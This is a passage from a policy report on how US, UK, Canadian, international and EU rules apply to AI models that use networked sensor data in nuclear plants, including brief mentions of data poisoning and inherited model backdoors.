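The containment fan is the hardest case. A false reading from its sensor can't stop the fan and could only mislead the staff who maintain it, so an owner could reasonably conclude that it would not harm a safety function. The rule doesn't specify whether bad advice counts as such harm. Owners don't have to submit this kind of site-specific analysis for approval, although the NRC can inspect it.

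The rule requires plants to be able to detect cyber attacks but doesn't require any particular software. The NRC sponsored the PUR-1 study of AI that classifies attacks, but Chatzidakis and colleagues state that their report sets no requirements, and they think plants are many years away from using such systems.

### What the 2026 proposals would change

A 2025 executive order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and the agency has since proposed several sets of changes. The NRC says its licensing overhaul would extend licence renewals, update the criteria for choosing sites and make it easier to use new fuels. The changes to 73.54 are in a separate security proposal, published on 26 June 2026.

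That proposal had not become law by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. If the NRC adopts the security proposal as written, plants will have 180 days after publication to comply.

The proposal keeps the main duties in section 73.54, including protecting data integrity, and a duty to evaluate changes to protected equipment before making them. Its most important change for sensor data is that applicants for new plants could choose to follow section 73.110 instead.

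The NRC wrote section 73.110 for its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, completed in March 2026. The section requires owners to protect digital equipment if an attack on it could lead to an off-site radiation dose above a reference value, currently 25 rem (250 millisieverts), or could defeat the plant's physical security. A false vibration reading that wears out a pump or forces a scram would often fall below that threshold, especially in a reactor with passive cooling.

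This approach directs effort towards preventing the worst outcomes and rewards designers who make those outcomes impossible, but it leaves the owner to decide how much to spend on preventing other harm. Read literally, it might also exclude a radiation monitor whose false readings could cause a needless evacuation, because the monitor does not prevent a release.

The NRC also wants to cut about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the revised guide among the drafts released in June. The agency argues that the guide should focus on safety and security, not general cyber hygiene. That distinction is hard to draw for sensor feeds, because an intruder who wants to alter readings may start with an ordinary weakness such as a default password.

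Finally, the proposal would abolish the separate procedure for reporting cyber attacks, which no plant has ever used. Owners have instead reported incidents through the general safety and security procedures, so the lack of reports under the separate one is poor evidence that attacks don't happen. Staff would also not have reported an attack if they mistook a falsified reading for a sensor fault.

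### Britain and Canada

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on operators justifying their arrangements than on lists of controls. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, an operator needs a security plan that ONR has approved. ONR's assessment principles describe the outcomes its inspectors look for, and the operator has to show that its arrangements achieve them. Safety law works similarly, requiring operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

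An operator that wanted to connect wireless sensors to an AI model would have to explain why the arrangement was safe and secure enough. This approach can accommodate new technology without new rules, but the result depends on both the operator and the inspector thinking of the right questions, such as what happens if the training data are false.

Canada uses standards more directly. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) can make a standard binding on a plant by writing it into the plant's licence. The relevant standard is CSA N290.7, which covers cyber security for nuclear facilities and was last revised in 2021. Canada also has a general standard for IIoT devices, CAN/DGSI 105, which El-Khatib and Madani say sets minimum requirements for security, confidentiality, integrity, availability and safety. Neither standard is specifically about AI that acts on sensor readings.

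### How three regulators map the risk of AI

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) began working together informally on new technologies in March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The main result is their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is their fullest joint account of how to think about AI. Its disclaimer states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two don't have to accept it.

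The paper sorts AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. The last example in the table comes from the paper, and the other three follow from its definitions.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | Role of the AI | Example that uses sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Advises | Diagnosing a worn circulating water pump |
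| 2 | Little or none | Acts | Moving the auxiliary rod at PUR-1 |
| 3 | Could be significant | Advises | Diagnosing an accident for control room operators |
| 4 | Could be significant | Acts | Optimised reactor control or protection |

Most of today's maintenance tools belong in region 1, where the regulators see the most room for flexibility. In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output before acting on it, and the paper calls for a robust way to check it. In region 4, a check may be possible in principle but too slow to be useful, so the AI must work correctly, or more robust equipment must limit the damage when it fails.

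The boundary between advice and action is less firm than it appears in the table. The paper warns that people who come to trust an AI system completely may stop checking it. A system approved for region 3 would then operate as if it were in region 4, even though nobody had changed the software.

The map also does not account for the quality of the sensor feed. Two accident-diagnosis systems could both belong in region 3 even if one used hardwired instruments and the other used 50 wireless sensors behind a single gateway. Being able to check an output is useful only if the person has other evidence to check it against.

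Elsewhere, the paper calls the quality and integrity of data critical and suggests monitoring for attempts to manipulate the AI. It also recommends using conventional systems to limit an AI model's inputs and outputs. If every output that the limits allow is safe, the plant doesn't have to rely on the model being right. The mechanical stop on the tank valve described earlier works this way.

The regulators prefer such limits partly because nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component, such as a neural network, is to fail. By contrast, engineers can estimate the reliability of a four-channel protection system from the failure rate of each channel. The paper adds that testing alone can't provide much assurance, because most AI systems are too complex to test adequately. It concludes that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard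 to justify.

For an AI adviser in a control room, the paper suggests a gap analysis. The operator first finds the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, then identifies what they fail to cover because the system uses AI, and adds protections for the remaining risk. This is practical advice, but the operator has no common list of gaps to look for.

### What has followed since 2024

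The three regulators planned to continue their joint work on AI. A briefing from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) included proposals for more of it, and the NRC describes the collaboration as part of its current international activities. The NRC also planned a sixth public workshop on AI, with updates on its AI strategy and its own use of AI.

These activities are ways to share knowledge and create no duties. The June 2026 draft guide for section 73.110, which includes extra analysis for networks that support AI, is closer to a requirement, but even the final version would describe an acceptable but optional method.

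### International guidance and standards

Governments draw on IAEA guidance when they write their own rules, though it doesn't bind plants directly. The agency's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018) covers security throughout the life of these systems. Later publications cover computer security techniques (2021) and the supply chain (2022). Together, these publications address many causes of false sensor readings, such as a compromised supplier or a poorly protected network.

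In 2023, the NRC reported that the IAEA was preparing a technical document on using AI in nuclear power, with guidance for different levels of autonomy and safety significance. In 2025, the IAEA published advice on managing instrumentation and control systems from design to decommissioning. El-Khatib and Madani note that this advice is not specific to IIoT data and may be of limited use for such data.

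The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards specifically for nuclear plants. Engineers use IEC 61226 to put each instrumentation and control (I&C) function in category A, B or C, according to its importance to safety. IEC 60880 covers software for category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C. For cyber security, IEC 62645 sets requirements for I&C and electrical systems, and IEC 63096 describes security controls.

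These standards make the first classification very important. If an owner decides that a maintenance model performs no function important to safety, the nuclear software standards don't apply to it. If the model falls into one of the categories, the standards apply but fit it badly. CNSC, ONR and NRC explain that the standards were not written with AI in mind, and that the usual software checks may not find all the errors in an AI system.

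IEC 62443, a broader set of standards for industrial control systems, requires a control system to validate its inputs. This would catch a malformed message or an impossible temperature, but not a believable false reading.

IEC 62443-1-6, a new part on how to apply these standards to the IIoT, was still in development in January 2026, according to El-Khatib and Madani. It should help owners secure the path from a wireless sensor to a cloud service. But it is a general industrial document about cyber security, so it is unlikely to settle how a nuclear plant should verify an AI model.

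### The EU's law on connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) places duties on companies that make, import or sell products with digital elements, including networked sensors. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited weaknesses from September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply products with secure default settings, protect data against unauthorised changes, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

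This should help with problems a plant can't easily fix, such as a password written into a sensor's code. It is less useful for products with very long lives. Lackner and Zarka give an average construction time of 92 months, so five years of support bought at the start of construction would end more than two and a half years before the plant opened.

Old plants may benefit less because the law exempts spare parts that replace identical components and are made to the same specifications. Most of its duties also don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them.

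### Is there really no standard?

In January 2026, El-Khatib and Madani found that no dedicated standard governed AI-driven IIoT in nuclear environments. The documents above support that finding, but many of them apply to parts of such a system.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | US regulation | Owners of US power plants |
| Regulatory Guide 5.71 | US guidance | Owners that commit to it in their security plans |
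| Nuclear Industries Security Regulations | UK regulation | Operators of British nuclear sites |
| CSA N290.7 | Canadian standard | Plants whose licences include it |
| Three-regulator AI paper | Shared principles | Nobody |
| IAEA computer security guidance | International guidance | Nobody, unless a government adopts it |
| IEC 62443 and the nuclear IEC standards | Voluntary standards | Nobody, unless a law, licence or contract adopts them |
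| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products |

Existing rules are strongest where a false reading could reach a safety system. In the US, plant owners must already secure protection channels against tampering by intruders. They must also evaluate the change before replacing a conventional controller with closed-loop AI. The rules are weaker for advisory AI, which is the kind that plants use.

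#### Training data

A rule that protects data inside a plant may not cover the copy that a supplier uses to train a model. El-Khatib and Madani add that the industry has no accepted, efficient way to track how IIoT data are used, and that it is often unclear who owns them. If staff later discover that a sensor gave wrong readings for six months, they may be unable to find every model trained on its data.

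The model's origin can be just as hard to trace. Developers increasingly adapt a general model that another organisation has trained, and El-Khatib and Madani warn that a hidden backdoor can survive the adaptation. A plant using such a model would inherit the backdoor even if it had carefully protected its own readings.

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk and requires such systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning. However, a model that only advises on maintenance may not count as a safety component. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

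#### Model updates

Retraining can change a model's outputs without changing its code. CNSC, ONR and NRC accept that models may need retraining as a plant changes, but warn that retraining can introduce new biases and that earlier evidence of good performance can quickly become out of date. In the US, an update to protected equipment needs an evaluation. There is still no definition of how much a model can change before its owner has to repeat the original tests, or of which trusted data the owner should use for them.

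One option is to keep a fixed set of verified readings, including examples of falsified ones, and test every new version of the AI system on them before use.

#### Non-safety AI that affects safety

The three-regulator paper gives an example of this problem. An AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. This happens even though the AI has no connection to the protection system and little direct effect on safety.

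Suppose the number of such shutdowns rises from one every two years to one a year. The NRC figures cited earlier for one reactor design give a 2.2 in 100,000 chance that the automatic protection system fails when needed. The yearly chance of a shutdown in which that system fails would therefore double, from about 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 45,000. Both probabilities are low, but no classification based on what the AI is connected to would have revealed the increase. Falsified vibration readings could have the same effect if they led a sound model to recommend less maintenance.

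A better test would be based on the decisions that depend on the AI. The paper already suggests asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss one, and whether staff can verify its output by other means. For IIoT, the last question should exclude means that use the same sensor feed.

#### Physical tampering

Cyber security rules cover attacks on digital systems, and physical security rules cover intruders and sabotage. Someone who warms a temperature sensor changes the data an AI model receives without touching any software. The NRC's proposed reporting rules would cover deliberate tampering with plant equipment, but staff would first have to recognise it as tampering. If the cyber team sees valid messages and the maintenance team sees a working sensor, each may conclude that another team is responsible for the problem.

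#### A new standard or better guidance

El-Khatib and Madani recommend combining IAEA guidance, IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 42001. Together they would cover more than any one of them alone, but ISO/IEC 42001 is a general standard for how organisations manage AI, so complying with it doesn't show that a particular model handles false readings well.

A dedicated standard could set out such a test, but agreeing on one would probably take years. In 2024, the three regulators thought AI standards for the nuclear industry were unlikely to arrive soon. Lackner and Zarka recommend practical guidance that international organisations and industry groups keep up to date, because security problems involving AI and connected devices are changing faster than official advice. Short guidance on training data, retraining and the classification of advisory AI could be ready sooner than a full standard, and regulators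 could apply it under existing rules.
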